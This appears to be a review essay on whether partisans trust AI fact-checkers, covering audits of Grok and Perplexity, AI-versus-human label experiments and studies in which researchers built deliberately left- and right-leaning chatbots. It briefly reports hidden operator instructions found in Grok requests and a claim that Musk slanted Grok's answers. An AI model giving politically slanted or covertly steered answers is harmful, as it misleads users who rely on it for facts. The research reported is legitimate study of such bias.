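If Republicans and Democrats consult different bots, it matters whether the bots agree. Renault and colleagues found that Grok and Perplexity gave the same rating to 52.6% of the posts that both had checked. On 13.6%, one bot rated the claim true and the other rated it false. On the remaining third, at least one bot gave an answer in between.

Renault and colleagues also compared the bots with human fact-checkers on 100 posts. Grok's ratings matched theirs 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's 57.7%, while the fact-checkers matched one another 64.0% of the time. Since the professionals disagreed with one another on more than a third of the posts, Grok's disagreements with them can't all be counted as errors. In a September 2026 revision, which Wack and Warren cite, three professional fact-checkers rated 188 posts. Grok-3, a model from 2025, agreed with a fact-checker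 57.9% of the time, almost as often as the fact-checkers agreed with each other (59.3%).

Wack and Warren found much more agreement between bots in their 2026 data. Perplexity's model agreed with 84.2% of the "true" verdicts they sampled from Grok and 79.8% of the "false" ones. The bots may have improved, but the comparison was also easier because it left out Grok's mixed verdicts and any claims that Perplexity could not resolve. Agreement is also weak evidence of accuracy if both systems draw on the same reports. Mantzarlis (2026) notes in *Who gets Grokked the most?* that Grok still relies on Wikipedia and Reuters, which its owner, Elon Musk, has disparaged, so Republicans who use Grok to avoid the mainstream media may still be getting much of its reporting.

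### Whether the systems lean

A chatbot can lean towards a party in its opinions and still be accurate about facts. If it prefers one party's tax plan but reports the budget figures correctly, a reader has good reason to ignore its advice but not yet to doubt its figures. Most audits of political lean have tested opinions.

In 2025, the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had about 10,000 Americans compare 24 models' answers to 30 political questions and say which way each answer leaned. Republicans, independents and Democrats alike judged nearly all the leading models to lean left, as the conservative site Issues & Insights (2026) notes in a list of such studies. Partisans tend to see neutral coverage as biased against them (the hostile media effect), so Democrats should have thought a neutral chatbot leaned right. That they also saw a left lean suggests that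 it was real and not just a Republican grievance. When Westwood and colleagues told the models to be neutral, people saw less slant, and Republicans became slightly more interested in using them.

A test before the 2026 midterms produced much starker numbers. Convovo, a research studio led by Tapan Parikh of Cornell University, asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 races and told them to name one candidate without hedging. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) relays the results from TechCrunch. Grok 4.7 picked the Republican in 92% of its answers, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol picked the Democrat in 97%. Both leaned somewhat less in districts that heavily favored the other party, where Grok picked the Republican 47 times out of 72 and GPT picked the Democrat 57 times out of 67.

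OpenAI objected that Convovo had used an interface for developers, so the results do not reflect what people see in ChatGPT. This is a fair point about ordinary use, since the app adds its own instructions and few users forbid it to hedge. But it does not explain why the forced answers nearly all went one way. Still, the 97% figure measures how consistent the lean is, not how strong, since a model that rated every Democrat at 51 and every Republican at 49 would pick the Democrat every time.

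The lean may also come partly from the web pages the models retrieve. TechCrunch reported that a Christian conservative voter guide appeared in the search results for 39% of Grok's answers, and the site of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23%. According to Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d'Elon Musk* (2026), Grok declined to choose in 27 of 30 cases when it had no access to the web. The sample is small, though, and Grok may have declined because it lacked current information. Convovo also noticed that some requests to Grok contained extra instructions that users could not see, which will not reassure people who already worry about how companies privately instruct their chatbots.

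None of this shows that either model gets facts wrong in its own side's favour, though there is some evidence that models do. *Alarming study finds top chatbots more likely to repeat falsehoods* (McDonald and Miller, 2026) describes a study in which ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude more often accepted false claims from the left, while Grok more often accepted false claims from the right. Such errors matter far more to a voter deciding whether to believe a chatbot's verdict than whom the chatbot would vote for.

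### Why an even-handed checker can flag one party more

Renault and colleagues found that both bots rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts inaccurate more often than posts from Democratic-leaning ones. This runs against the suspicion that Musk's company has built Grok to protect his political side, but it looks like confirmation to a Republican who suspects all AI of leaning left.

The number of posts a checker flags from each party cannot settle whether it leans. Suppose two parties each publish 1,000 posts, and 200 of Party A's and 100 of Party B's are false. A checker that catches 90% of false posts and wrongly flags 10% of true ones, whichever party wrote them, would flag 260 of Party A's posts and 180 of Party B's.

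| | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|
| False posts flagged | 180 | 90 |
| True posts flagged by mistake | 80 | 90 |
| All flags | 260 | 180 |

Party A gets 44% more flags, even though the checker wrongly flags fewer of its true posts. But a biased checker could produce the same totals. If each party had published 100 false posts, and the checker had caught 90 of each party's but also wrongly flagged 170 of Party A's true posts and 90 of Party B's, the flags would again number 260 and 180. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing which posts were false, and the parties often disagree about that too.

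Mohsen Mosleh and colleagues tried to get round this problem in a 2024 paper in *Nature*. They followed 9,000 politically active Twitter users from the 2020 election. Those who had shared a pro-Trump hashtag were later suspended 4.4 times as often as those who had shared a pro-Biden one. The Trump supporters had also shared many more links to low-quality news sites. This held when politically balanced groups of ordinary people rated the sites, and even when only Republicans did. A platform that punished bad links without regard to party would therefore have suspended more Trump supporters. Hegemann cites the paper as a reason she tested her labels on Republicans.

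Critics can still object that a rating for a whole site is weak evidence about a particular article, and that ordinary people may give unfamiliar sites low ratings whether or not they are accurate. The data also come mostly from the years when Trump dominated American politics, so they do not show that Republicans will always share more falsehoods. Mosleh and colleagues showed that unequal suspensions were not enough to prove Twitter unfair, but did not claim that it had been fair.

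In 2025, Renault, Mosleh and Rand counted the posts that Community Notes had marked as misleading and found 2.3 times as many by Republicans as by Democrats. Marking a post requires agreement between users who usually disagree, so it is hard to attribute the gap to left-wing raters. However, the posts that people choose to write notes about are not a random sample.

The choice of posts also affects the chatbots' figures. Professional fact-checkers mostly pick claims they expect to be false. Wack and Warren found that only 8% of verdicts were "true" in a collection of checks by 39 organisations. Grok checks whatever posts people ask about, and it judged 51.4% of those on which it gave a clear verdict to be true. But Renault and colleagues found that Democrats and Republicans were both more likely to request checks on posts by Republicans, so one party's posts can receive most of the checks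 even when users choose them.

### The "woke AI" order and the companies' own tests

In July 2025, President Trump responded to complaints about left-leaning AI by signing an order titled *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It directs federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful about facts and ideologically neutral, and gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its main example of a dogma that models should not favour. The order applies only to government purchases. Because its main example is a set of ideas from one political side, people on that side also have little reason to see it as a guarantee of neutrality.

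The argument continued in late 2026, when Vice President JD Vance warned that the people who build AI will push their politics into its answers. Molloy (2026) replied in *The Right’s “Liberal Bias” Con Is Alive and Well* that Vance seemed to exempt Musk, the one owner who had been caught doing this.

AI companies have also published their own tests. In October 2025, OpenAI described one with about 500 questions on 100 topics, some worded neutrally and some slanted. A model graded the answers for faults such as presenting a political opinion as the chatbot's own or covering only one side. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 showed 30% less bias than earlier models, and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers showed any sign of political bias. The second figure is low partly because most of what people ask ChatGPT has nothing to do with politics.

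Anthropic, which makes Claude, published a test in November 2025 that used 1,350 pairs of requests. Each pair asked for the same thing from opposite sides, such as an essay for a policy and an essay against it, and a model graded whether the two answers were equally helpful. Claude Sonnet 4.5 treated both sides evenly in 94% of pairs, Grok 4 in 96%, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in 97% and GPT-5 in 89%, though all four models are now out of date.

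Grok's high score and Convovo's 92% could both be accurate even if Convovo had not used a newer model, because a chatbot can write equally good essays for both parties and still pick the same one whenever it has to choose. Neither test measures whether the chatbot makes more factual mistakes against a distrustful voter's side than against the other, which is what she most needs to know. On factual questions, equal treatment can even be a fault, because sometimes only one side is right. She also has little reason to accept a company's word about its own product, but Anthropic released its test for anyone to run, so a group she trusts could at least repeat it.

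## Experiments that change the named author: AI, human expert or crowd

Audits show how a chatbot behaves, but not whether a distrustful reader will believe it. To study that, many researchers write one fact-check and change only the line that says who made it. Some people in the voter's position, chosen at random, would read that an AI had found the governor headline false, and others would read that human experts had. The verdict and reasons stay the same, so the comparison isolates the effect of the named author. Researchers often ask participants afterwards who the message named, because a label that nobody noticed can't have had an effect.

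### How an AI label changes partisan ratings

Chung, Moon and Jones-Jang (2023) recruited 645 American Democrats and Republicans for *AI as an Apolitical Referee*. According to the University of Florida's *Using Alternative Sources to Decrease Partisan Biases in the Fact-Checking Process*, each participant read a simulated Facebook post with misinformation about one of the two parties, then a message that called the post false. The named source of the message was human experts, AI, a crowd of users, or experts working with AI. Participants rated how accurate, trustworthy, unbiased and objective they found the message.

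Partisans found a correction less credible when it cleared the party they oppose. This gap in credibility was significantly smaller when the correction named AI or a crowd as its author than when it named experts. The gap remained when the correction named the mixed team, but it was much smaller among participants who strongly believed that AI is unbiased and error-free.

Partisans resisted the same unwelcome verdict less when it came from AI than when it came from experts. This suggests that suspicion of the experts explains part of the gap that Chung and colleagues call motivated reasoning.

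A small gap can also mean that nobody believes the source much. If readers rate an expert's correction 6 out of 7 when it helps their party and 4 when it helps the other, the gap is two points. A source that everybody rates 3 has no gap, but it convinces fewer people on both sides. Something like this may have happened with the crowd, which participants rated the least reliable of the four sources. According to the University of Florida summary, AI-assisted checking shrank the gap without making the message less credible, though participants still trusted the experts most overall.

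The same three researchers found a similar pattern for corrections about COVID-19 (Moon, Chung and Jones-Jang, 2023, *How Can We Fight Partisan Biases in the COVID-19 Pandemic?*). Attributing a correction to AI or a consensus of users reduced partisan bias compared with attributing it to human experts.

Moon and Kahlor (2025), in *Fact-checking in the age of AI*, tested other scientific topics. Their participants read a false Twitter post in which a politician accused the other party of wrongdoing, such as hiding the dangers of nuclear waste or sending COVID funds to its own side. A fact-check from either human scientists or AI then refuted the post with evidence. According to University of Florida's *Don't Believe Everything You Read Online*, party loyalty affected participants' ratings less when the fact-check came from AI. Participants were more likely to call the AI fact-check objective,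 balanced and trustworthy even when it cleared the other party, so the partisan gap in ratings narrowed at least partly because the side it didn't favour rated it higher. They also put less trust in the refuted stories that had helped their own side, and this measure is closer to a change of belief than a rating of the fact-check.

Moon is an author of all three studies, so together they are weaker evidence than three separate teams would have provided.

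### Effects on belief and engagement

*Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking* (Chae and Tewksbury, 2024) reports three experiments with 3,978 participants in total. Some participants read fact-checks that named human authors. Others learned that AI had either written the fact-check or automatically found one written by humans. Fact-checks involving AI still improved people's ability to tell true claims from false ones, even among participants who did not view AI favourably beforehand.

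In some cases, Republicans also saw less political bias in the fact-checks when they knew AI was involved. Chae and Tewksbury conclude only that the AI's involvement did not weaken the effect, not that AI persuades Republicans better. Neither kind of fact-check changed how participants felt about the politicians concerned.

Hegemann's experiment did find a difference between labels. It measured whether Republicans liked, shared or commented on misleading posts. The posts endorsed real statements by Donald Trump, so every label on a misleading post corrected the participants' own side. The table shows how many percentage points each label cut engagement by, compared with unlabelled misleading posts.

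| Source named on the label | People who reacted to at least one post | All participants | Weighted to resemble US Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checkers | 1.0 (could be chance) | 1.5 | 0.9 (could be chance) |
| Other users | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| AI | 2.3 | 2.8 | 2.5 |

The AI label's lead over fact-checkers held in all three analyses, but the lead of other users' labels held only in the main one. Hegemann concludes that independent fact-checkers do not influence how Republicans engage, which is too strong, since their labels did reduce engagement when she counted everybody. The AI label's 1.3-point lead is small, equal to about one fewer person reacting for every 77 who see a labelled post.

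In *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement*, Hegemann (2025) suggests that Republicans may see AI as less biased than fact-checkers or other users. That would fit the studies by Moon and colleagues, but Hegemann recruited no Democrats, so her experiment can't show whether an AI label brings the parties closer together.

Hoq, Facciani and Weninger (2025), in *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception*, asked 1,000 people to rate the accuracy of 21 political headlines from 0 to 10. One group saw ChatGPT's assessment of each headline, on a scale from accurate to inaccurate. Another saw ratings of political bias from the news service Ground News. A third saw those ratings reversed, and a control group saw neither. Ground News's ratings had less effect on conservatives than on liberals and moderates, while people of different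 politics rated the headlines fairly similarly when they saw ChatGPT's assessments.

The title of the paper is misleading, because Ground News raised the average accuracy rating slightly more than ChatGPT did. The experiment also varied more than the named author, since ChatGPT judged whether a headline was accurate while Ground News described its political lean. Conservatives may therefore have been reacting to the kind of information rather than its source. Participants rated headlines that ChatGPT called accurate far above those it called inaccurate, but some of the headlines it called inaccurate would have looked less plausible even without a label. Liberals reacted most strongly to an "inaccurate" verdict, and conservatives reacted more moderately.

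### Studies in which AI labels help only some readers, or hurt

Guohou Shan, Jason Thatcher and Sunil Wattal found a sharper political difference in an *MIS Quarterly* study, summarised in Leeds School of Business' *AI fact‑checking works, but mostly for progressives*. They ran two experiments with 370 social media users in the United States and the United Kingdom, using posts about climate change, vaccines, immigration and taxes. Each post carried a fact-check by AI, a fact-check by humans or none, and appeared to come from a source with a high or low reputation. Participants said how believable they found the post and whether they would share or discuss it.

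AI fact-checks reduced belief in false posts more than human fact-checks did, but mainly among progressives. Conservatives reacted about equally to both and often relied more on the reputation of the news source. *Online Misinformation and Fact-Checking* (Shan, 2024) reports that the AI's advantage among progressives could be larger when the person posting had a high reputation.

This result appears to be the opposite of Hegemann's, but a sample of 370 is small once divided by country, politics, checker and reputation. If conservatives had responded slightly better to AI, by the 1.3 points Hegemann found, a sample this size would almost certainly have been too small to detect it. The difference among progressives is also less certain than the headline suggests.

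In *Fact-Checking Misinformation in the Age of AI*, Zhang, Fang and Pan (2026) gave 480 people corrections on health or social topics, some based on facts and some on logic. The corrections named a human, an AI or both as the fact-checker. People rated corrections credited to the AI lower in quality than those credited to the human and had more negative attitudes towards them, but rated those credited to both higher. Both labels that mentioned AI also triggered the machine heuristic more strongly, so thinking of a checker as a machine does not always improve how people rate its work.

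Liao, Lee and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for such mixed results in *When an AI Says It Is False*. They showed 291 American adults headlines that either an AI or human fact-checkers had flagged as false, and found that participants trusted the two about equally. Participants considered the AI objective and precise but faulted it for lacking human judgment. In Penn State's *Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons*, Liao argues that these two views cancel out, so studies that ask only which checker people trust more get inconsistent answers.

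The theory predicted something similar. However, the researchers measured these views of machines rather than assigning them at random, so something else about the participants could explain both their views and their trust. Each of the six versions of the experiment also had only about 50 people, which is too few to establish that people trust AI and humans equally.

An AI fact-checker may have an advantage over a human one among people who distrust human authorities in general. Lan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Agency in Fact‐Checking*, showed 506 Beijing residents one of two conspiracy stories, about an air crash or about the drug company Pfizer, with a warning from an AI or a human fact-checker. The source of the warning made no difference to how credible participants found the story. But the more they suspected people in power of hidden schemes, the more the AI label led them to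 see the checker as precise and objective. Those who saw it that way were also more willing to correct other people. In this study, however, the AI's advantage appeared only in what participants said they would do.

### What happens when the label is on an argument

A chatbot's reply often includes an argument for its verdict. In a July 2024 experiment reported in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025), 1,601 Americans read a short argument about one of four policies, such as paying college athletes. OpenAI's GPT-4o, now an old model, wrote all the arguments. Some participants were told that the author was an expert AI, some that it was a human policy expert, and some were told nothing about the author.

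The arguments moved people's support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label made them 1.04 points less persuasive than the human label did, but the 95% confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) ran from 2.89 points less to 0.80 points more. The AI label made almost no difference compared with no label. The experiment therefore makes a large penalty for the AI label unlikely but does not rule out a modest one, such as 2.89 points, which would be 30% of the arguments' average effect. The labels also did not significantly change how accurate people thought the arguments were.

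Labeling political messages as AI-generated didn't stop people from believing them, and inattention can't explain this, because 92% of participants believed the label (Hedrih, 2026, *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing*). The one exception was older people, for whom messages scored about three points lower with the AI label than with the human one.

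Gallegos and colleagues found no difference between the parties. But only 20% of their participants were Republicans, or roughly 107 for each authorship label, and the researchers chose policies because few people hold firm views on them. The researchers suggest that logical, evidence-based writing may be credible whoever wrote it. If so, the result may not extend to a "false" label with no explanation, which gives readers little to judge except its source.

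The named author mattered much more in *Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026). In January 2026, 505 Americans each rated the logic of 32 comments on news articles. Half the comments contained a fallacy. One argued that because fear of snakes has long saved lives in Nepal, people there should stick to the tradition. Everyone saw the same comments, but the named author varied.

| Named author | Average rating of comments with a fallacy (out of 5) |
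|---|---|
| Human | 3.35 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| None | 2.40 |

Sound comments scored about the same under every label, averaging 3.84. People told good arguments from bad ones much better when they thought an AI had written them. Good arguments scored about 1.3 points higher than bad ones under the AI label, and about 0.5 points higher under the human label.

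People treated comments labelled as AI almost like unlabelled ones, but were lenient towards those labelled as human. Without the unlabelled group, this leniency would have looked like harshness towards AI. People also finished about three minutes sooner when the label named a human or a human with AI assistance, which suggests that they checked the reasoning less carefully. These are very large effects for a label, and other researchers should try to repeat them. The commenters were anonymous and the topics deliberately neutral, so the study doesn't show how partisans would treat a named expert.

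### Why the results conflict

The findings conflict partly because researchers measured different outcomes. Partisan bias fell most clearly in ratings of the fact-check itself. Chae and Tewksbury measured discernment and found that AI involvement did not harm it, while Gallegos and colleagues measured support for a policy and found no clear effect. Whether a reader considers a message fair or objects to its source doesn't determine whether she changes her mind.

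Jia and Lee (2024), in *Journalistic interventions matter*, surveyed 1,003 American adults in March 2022. Respondents rated labels from professional fact-checkers as more effective than labels from algorithms, by 4.24 to 4.02 on a seven-point scale. Republicans rated every kind of label lower than Democrats did. These ratings suggest that fact-checkers would have the most effect on Republicans, but in Hegemann's study they had the least.

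The human chosen for comparison also matters. Chung and colleagues compared AI with experts, Moon and Kahlor compared it with scientists, Gallegos compared it with a policy expert, and Nahar compared it with an unknown commenter. In Hegemann's experiment, AI did better than fact-checkers but not better than other users. Many Republicans suspect fact-checkers of bias, so AI's advantage may reflect their low opinion of fact-checkers more than a high opinion of AI.

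Results for mixed human-AI teams are even harder to compare across studies. Nahar's participants took "human with AI assistance" to mean human ideas that an AI had polished, and "AI with human assistance" to mean AI ideas that a human had refined. They rated the two very differently. This could be why the partisan gap seen with experts also appeared with the mixed team in one study, while the mixed team earned the best quality ratings in another.

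Attitudes to AI may also have changed. Hegemann cites a 2020 experiment by Yaqub and colleagues in which an AI label made Republicans more willing to share false posts. Five years later, her AI label made them less willing to engage. The *MIS Quarterly* experiments used news from 2020 and 2022, when few people had talked to a chatbot. These results fit a change over time, but the studies used different posts and measures, and nobody has run the same experiment at both dates.

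Most of these labels were just "AI". A participant in 2020 might have pictured a spam filter, while one in 2026 might picture ChatGPT or Grok, and Republicans and Democrats may picture different products. Results for a generic AI can't show how people would treat a system whose owner they know and dislike.

The topic could matter too. Kim and Lee (2025), in *Balancing Artificial Intelligence and Human Expertise*, ran an experiment in South Korea and the United States. They concluded that AI may be better suited to checking hard news, and human experts to checking soft news, which involves more subjective information.

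Related experiments have tested whether naming AI as the author of a news article affects its credibility. Kim, Lee and Park combined 41 results from 31 studies and found that people consider news slightly less credible when its label names AI instead of a human. Wang and Huang, in *The Impact of Machine Authorship on News Audience Perceptions*, had earlier found a small loss of credibility across 30 experiments. These results may not apply to fact-checks, because readers may want a reporter's judgment in a news story but impartiality in a political dispute. The studies by Moon and colleagues suggest that AI appeals to people mainly because it seems impartial.

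Waddell (2026), in *The effects of AI attribution source priming and story topic*, tested several explanations for the conflicting findings on news articles in an experiment with 820 people. He varied the named author, whether participants' attention was drawn to the source, and whether the story was about data or a polarising subject. The named author made no significant difference to most outcomes. If the true effect of a label is usually close to zero, chance will often produce small gains in one study of a few hundred participants and small losses in another, which would explain some of the conflict.

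### One label and regular use

All these experiments measure how participants react to an AI they have just encountered. Hegemann's participants each saw an AI label on about three misleading posts, in a session that typically lasted 11 minutes. People who use a chatbot every week also learn which side its verdicts tend to help, and a few unwelcome verdicts can make them suspect bias, as the voter did, even if all the verdicts were correct.

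The AI label's advantage with partisans could therefore wear off. An AI that flags more Republican posts, as Grok and Perplexity did on X, may come to seem as partisan to Republicans as human fact-checkers do. Regular use could instead build trust if people keep asking about things they can check themselves. To find out which happens, researchers would have to follow the same people for months while the AI sometimes ruled for their side and sometimes against it.

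Experiments would also have to let the AI write its own answers. Label experiments deliberately keep the text the same, but real chatbots and human fact-checkers write differently, and the text can change the label's effect. In the analysis by Kim and colleagues, the penalty for naming AI was larger when a human had actually written the article.

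## Experiments that change the AI's apparent political side

Most of those labels identified the source only as "AI", without mentioning an owner or a political leaning. The voter's objection to her chatbot is more specific, because she suspects the company behind it of favouring the governor's party. In theory, such a suspicion should weaken a verdict much more than an AI label does. Researchers have tested this by warning people that a chatbot is biased against their party, by building chatbots that do lean politically, and by telling people which product wrote a fact-check.

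### A warning that the chatbot favours the other party

ChatGPT may persuade people partly because they consider it neutral. *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?*, in Tech Policy Press, is the researchers' own account of one early test of this idea. All participants talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o, but the researchers varied whom participants thought they were talking to. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) object in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* that earlier research only measured how neutral people thought AI was, so they set out to change that belief.

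In December 2025 and January 2026, researchers asked Americans on Prolific about six economic claims that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. They chose claims that would not all suit one party, and 93% of people agreed at least moderately with one or more. Each of the 2,144 participants in the final sample then had a three-round conversation with GPT-4.1, a now outdated OpenAI model, about a claim they had agreed with. The researchers instructed the model to persuade participants of the economists' view without making up evidence. Before and after the conversation, participants chose between the claim and its opposite and rated their agreement from 0 to 4. Anyone who switched to the economists' statement scored 0.

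Just before the conversation, participants saw one of four screens, chosen at random. The first only asked them to wait. The second gave a general notice that no AI system is perfectly neutral, that companies try to reduce bias, and that users should not treat its answers as final. The third warned them that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. Republicans read about left-leaning material from mainstream media and universities, and Democrats read about right-leaning material from cable news and X.

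The fourth screen repeated the warning and added facts about Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Republicans learned that he had once compared Donald Trump to Hitler and had given $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden, and saw a photo of him with the Democrat Nancy Pelosi. Democrats learned that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund, and saw a photo of him with Trump.

| Screen before the conversation | Average fall in agreement with the false claim | Loss of effect (95% confidence interval) |
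|---|---|---|
| Waiting screen | 1.20 points | |
| General notice about AI bias | About the same | None detected |
| Warning about training data | 0.93 points | 23% (9% to 35%) |
| Warning about training data and Altman | 0.86 points | 28% (16% to 40%) |

The strongest warning also made complete changes of mind rarer. Of the participants who saw the waiting screen, 34.4% ended up either not agreeing at all with the false claim or siding with the economists, compared with 22.1% of those who saw the warning. The facts about Altman seem to have added little, since the difference between the two warnings could easily be due to chance.

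Warning Democrats that ChatGPT leans right lowered their trust about as much as warning Republicans that it leans left. Audits give more support to the claim that it leans left, so the Democrats were responding to the weaker claim. Everything the participants read about Altman was true, which suggests that a critic from either party could damage trust in a chatbot without lying. DiGiuseppe and Robison told all participants afterwards that research on the direction of AI bias was inconclusive.

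A loss of 28% is much smaller than one might expect from the theory. In the voter's case, a 50% suspicion of slant removed about four-fifths of the verdict's effect, leaving her at 30% instead of 69%. On the same figures, a suspicion of about 9% would remove 28%. The comparison is rough because agreement ratings are not probabilities, but the participants behaved like people with a mild suspicion. This is plausible, since the warnings mentioned only "subtle biases" that might appear, and between 20% and 24% of participants could not correctly say afterwards which bias, if any, the researchers had mentioned. The participants also heard arguments that they could judge for themselves, while the voter had only a verdict.

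### How people reacted in the conversation

People who distrusted the chatbot might have stopped making an effort, dismissed its evidence or argued with it. To find out which, DiGiuseppe and Robison counted the words each person wrote. They also had another OpenAI model, GPT-5 mini, compare transcripts in pairs and pick the more argumentative person and, in a separate run, the more dismissive one. Each transcript was compared about 30 times per trait, and a statistical model turned the results into a score for each person, much as chess ratings are calculated from who beat whom.

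People who saw the strongest warning wrote more and argued more than those who saw the waiting screen, but were not clearly more dismissive. DiGiuseppe and Robison think motivated reasoning explains this best, because the warning reminded people of their party and gave them a reason to defend their views. But their definition of arguing includes demanding justification, which a careful person might also do after hearing that a source could be slanted. For some participants, arguing may also have been a result of being unconvinced rather than its cause.

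Other results from the same experiment fit the idea that participants were carefully weighing the source at least as well as the idea that they were defending their party. The warnings reduced persuasion whether or not the false claim matched the usual position of the participant's party, and their effect was not clearly larger on strong partisans than on weak ones. People who were mainly defending their party should have resisted persuasion most when the false claim was one their party usually supports. But these comparisons split the sample into smaller groups, so they could have missed modest differences. A better test would also have told some participants that ChatGPT favoured their own party.

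The warnings also affected what people thought of AI afterwards. Compared with the waiting-screen group, people who saw the strongest warning rated the chatbot's arguments as less persuasive (*d* = 0.31) and were less willing to use ChatGPT to challenge their opinions again (*d* = 0.20). They were also less supportive of politicians using AI to learn about policy (*d* = 0.24). Their general trust in AI chatbots was only slightly lower (*d* = 0.10). These effects are fairly small, but the drop in willingness could matter more in daily life than in the experiment, where everyone had to talk to the chatbot.

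### Chatbots that really do lean

DiGiuseppe and Robison kept the chatbot the same and changed what people believed about it. Two studies by He and colleagues changed the chatbot itself and left participants to work out its political leaning. In the first, 412 Americans rated their trust in eight recent political headlines on a five-point scale. They then checked four headlines with a left-leaning version of GPT-5.1 and four with a right-leaning version, in random order, and rated each headline again.

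Participants saw a list of example news outlets that each bot used, and the links in its answers carried blue badges for left-leaning sources and red ones for right-leaning sources. Nobody told participants that the bots were partisan. Each answer began with a verdict of true, false or unverifiable. The bots had to cite at least three sources from their own side's media and, where possible, one or two human fact-checking services such as Snopes. Participants had to ask at least one question about each headline and could ask as many as they liked.

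He and colleagues then calculated two distances for each participant and headline, using seven-point scales from liberal to conservative:

bot distance = |participant's own position − where the participant placed the bot|

headline distance = |participant's own position − where other people placed the headline|.

A slightly liberal person who sees the bot as moderate is at a distance of 1 from it, while a person at one end of the scale who places the bot at the other end is at a distance of 6. For the second measure, a separate group of 356 people had rated how good or bad each headline would be for Democrats and Republicans if it were true.

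Most participants recognised which way the bots leaned, but this made little difference to how far they followed them. Correct verdicts raised trust in true headlines by an average of 0.93 points and lowered trust in false ones by 0.78. For false headlines, He and colleagues found no sign that the distance between participant and bot mattered. For true headlines, it mattered only in combination with the distance to the headline. According to their model, each extra step between participant and bot changed the gain in trust by

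0.099 − 0.051 × headline distance.

When a headline is close to the participant's own side, a more distant bot should be slightly more convincing. Once the headline is more than about two steps away, a more distant bot should be less convincing. This is roughly what the theory of suspected slant predicts, since a voter can attribute an opposing bot's verdict to bias only when the verdict hurts her own party.

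Only the first half of this pattern held up when He and colleagues compared groups directly. For true headlines far from the participant's position, bots that seemed moderately distant raised trust more than bots that seemed very distant. In random pairs of rating changes, one from each group, the moderately distant bot's change would be larger more often than smaller, by 27 percentage points. For headlines close to the participant's own side, the differences between bots could all be due to chance.

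The theory also predicts that people will resist an opposing bot when it rejects a false story they like, but they did not. The sources of the headlines may explain this. He and colleagues took all the false headlines from fact-checking sites, so the bots could often link to a published fact-check of the same claim. Only 38% of the true headlines came from fact-checking organisations, and the rest came from Reuters and the Associated Press. To judge those, participants may have had to rely more on the partisan outlets the bot cited.

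The measure of bot distance is weakened by its timing, since participants placed the bots on the political scale after using them. Someone annoyed by a verdict may have placed the bot further from her own views, so the distance may partly result from her disbelief. The lean that the researchers built into the bots does not have this problem. By that measure, trust in true headlines still rose more when the bot was on the participant's side, but the difference was negligible.

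He and colleagues suggest that the bot's side mattered so little because people see machines as objective, but they did not test this by comparing the bots with human partisans. Lee and colleagues found that warnings from fact-checkers openly presented as favouring one party still corrected false beliefs, so people may not need to think of a checker as a machine to learn from one that favours the other party.

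### Which chatbot people choose

In their second study, He and colleagues let 293 other Americans read the same descriptions and lists of outlets, then pick one of the two bots to use for all eight headlines. Among liberals, 88.8% chose the left-leaning bot, as did 75.4% of moderates, while 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. A bot's apparent politics therefore influenced whether people used it far more than whether they believed it after using it. The more than one-third of conservatives who chose the left-leaning bot may have preferred its outlets, or they may not have thought about its politics, since the menu did not mention politics.

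People who chose their own bot responded to correct verdicts at least as strongly as participants in the first study. Their trust rose by 1.09 points for true headlines and fell by 0.85 for false ones. Trust in a false headline fell less when the headline favored the participant's own side, which is consistent with motivated reasoning. Too few people picked a bot from the other side to show whether such a bot would have been less effective.

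Conservatives who chose the bot that shared their politics were choosing a slightly less accurate one. Across the two studies, the right-leaning bot correctly judged between 80% and 86% of true headlines, compared with 88% to 91% for the left-leaning bot, and it was also slightly less accurate on false headlines. Participants often followed the bots when the bots were wrong, so choosing the less accurate bot could leave a person with more false beliefs even if she judged each answer on its merits.

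### When the chatbot is Grok

The lists of outlets gave participants only hints about two unfamiliar bots, whereas Grok has a well-known owner and a political reputation. In a preregistered survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues tested whether people respond differently to fact-checks by Grok and Perplexity when they know which model wrote them. The fact-checks improved the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks had in other studies. But when the researchers disclosed that Grok was the author, responses split by party. Naming Perplexity caused no such split, perhaps because its owner has no strong political reputation.

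Republicans presumably favoured Grok more than Democrats did, and they also use it more on X. In a Bluesky thread about the results, Rand added that trust in Grok is highly polarised too, and described the trend as "different political tribes, different AI referees".

The split probably comes more from Grok's name and owner than from what it writes. With Westwood and Grimmer, Hall studied how Americans perceive the slant of AI models, and reports in *AI's Political Architecture* that people judged Grok's answers to contentious questions to be the most left-wing of any model's. The study covered models released by late summer 2025, roughly when Renault and colleagues collected their data from X. A Republican who trusted Grok because of Musk's politics could therefore have been relying on a model that other Republicans judged to be left-leaning from its answers to political questions. Newer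 versions may differ, since Grok 4.7 strongly preferred Republican candidates in Convovo's test.

### Why suspicion matters more in some experiments

In all three experiments, people moved towards the AI's answer on average. Suspecting the AI of having a political side reduced this effect in some conditions but barely changed it in others. The reduction was largest in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, where warnings removed about a quarter of the effect, and smallest in He and colleagues' experiment, where bots lost very little influence when they were on the opposing political side.

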